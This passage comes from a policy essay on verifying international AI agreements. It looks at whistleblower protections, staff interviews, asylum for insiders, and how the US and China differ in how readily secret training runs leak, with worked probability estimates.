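US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or security vulnerabilities connected with AI, and would stop companies from making staff sign those rights away. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double the lost pay.

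All these laws have whistleblowers report to an authority in their own country. This helps when a company is hiding something from its government, because that government can then notify its rival, but not when the government itself is hiding the event. An American engineer who told Beijing about a secret training run could face prosecution under the Economic Espionage Act, which carries up to 15 years in prison. Beijing would more likely learn about the run from the press, but whistleblowers have the least protection when they talk to reporters.

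### Using insiders in an agreement

An international agreement could give staff a safer way to report violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways to check compliance, which it calls layers. Three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The other three rely on security features in AI chips or on devices attached to them. The whistleblower programmes would be narrow in scope and non-public, so that staff could report a violation without publishing trade secrets.

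Baker and colleagues rate the measures that rely on people as the most readily available, because they need little or no new technology. They consider the measures' effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic, judging whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, with strong precedents. But much of that precedent comes from inspectors who could confront the people they questioned with physical evidence, as in Iraq in 1995. Baker and colleagues' more cautious rating seems better supported for AI, where nobody has tried such a programme.

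The chance that random interviews will expose a hidden run depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 staff, 100 of whom know. If inspectors interview 30 staff at random, they have a 96% chance of meeting at least one person who knows. But if each of those people has a 90% chance of lying without being caught, the chance of exposing the run is only 26%. If only 10 people know, as could be possible with secrecy like that at the Soviet virus institute, the chance drops to 3%.

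More reliable lie detection could raise these figures. Baker and colleagues mention this possibility but warn that the technology would be open to abuse. It would also produce false alarms. A test that wrongly flagged one honest person in 20 would have a 79% chance of flagging at least one of 30 honest staff. Inspectors would therefore have to treat a failed test as a reason to check records rather than as proof.

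Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent, but the three that rely on people could easily fail together. A government that limits a secret to ten loyal engineers makes them less likely to blow the whistle, harder to find in interviews and harder for foreign spies to recruit. A second layer that relies on people therefore adds less assurance than a device on the chips would.

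Whistleblowers also need protection from their own government. An agreement could guarantee them asylum abroad, and would have to include their families, whom the government could otherwise threaten. In a partial precedent, the UN Security Council authorised inspectors in November 2002 to take Iraqi scientists and their families out of the country for interviews, but the inspectors had not done so when the war began four months later. A government can keep people from reaching the border, so the guarantee would work best for staff who already travel abroad.

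Asylum can make a true account less convincing. American officials have often pointed to Russia's sheltering of Snowden when questioning his motives, so a neutral country would be a better host than a rival. The prospect of asylum also gives people a reason to make things up, as Western intelligence services learned from an Iraqi defector who invented mobile weapons laboratories. Inspectors could reduce this risk by making asylum depend on how honest a report is rather than how dramatic, and by asking for details they could check, such as a date, a location or a file name.

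### When one side leaks more

Every AI case in this section comes from an American company. Reporters Without Borders ranked the United States 57th and China 178th out of 180 for press freedom in 2025. American researchers change employers often and can give interviews to a free press. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States. China encourages insiders to report misconduct in some industries, and its government promised rewards in a 2019 document, but the reports go to the authorities.

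Suppose a hidden American project has a 5% chance of exposure each month and a hidden Chinese one has a 0.5% chance. In the earlier model, a penalty worth 20 months of secrecy is just enough to deter the United States, but deterring China would take a penalty ten times as large. An agreement that relied on leaks would therefore constrain the United States much more than China, and American negotiators would have good reason to refuse it.

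The absence of contradiction reassures Beijing more than it reassures Washington. If each side begins with 70% trust in a notification and hears no contradiction for a year, Beijing's trust in Washington rises to 81%, while Washington's trust in Beijing rises to only 71%. The more open state can more easily convince others that it is honest. But Chinese officials who are used to state control of the press could suspect that Washington had arranged the silence, or that a critical employee was part of a deception.

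In December 2019, the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues about a new virus, and his message spread online within hours. Police reprimanded him a few days later. His case suggests that Chinese insiders may speak up quickly, even without legal protection, when they see a danger to people around them, but a hidden training run poses no such obvious danger.

The difference may depend as much on who runs a project as on which country it is in. The lowest leak rate in the table comes from an American intelligence agency. If Washington moved its most advanced AI work into a classified programme, leaks could become nearly as rare as in China. A rival can also learn secrets without a public leak. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme, while the public knew nothing about it. American and Chinese intelligence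 services presumably try to recruit AI staff as spies too. Neither government will tell the other how well it is doing, so neither can be sure how likely its own secrets are to get out.

The two states could compensate for unequal leaks with evidence that doesn't depend on free speech. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, which gives American testers more to examine than Chinese testers get from most American developers. The United States could also ask for inspections or monitoring devices at Chinese data centres, in exchange for what China already learns from American newspapers. China might answer that American reporting is not a concession, since the US government can't stop it. China would have less reason to object if both sides accepted the same inspections, but the United States would still be more exposed to leaks.
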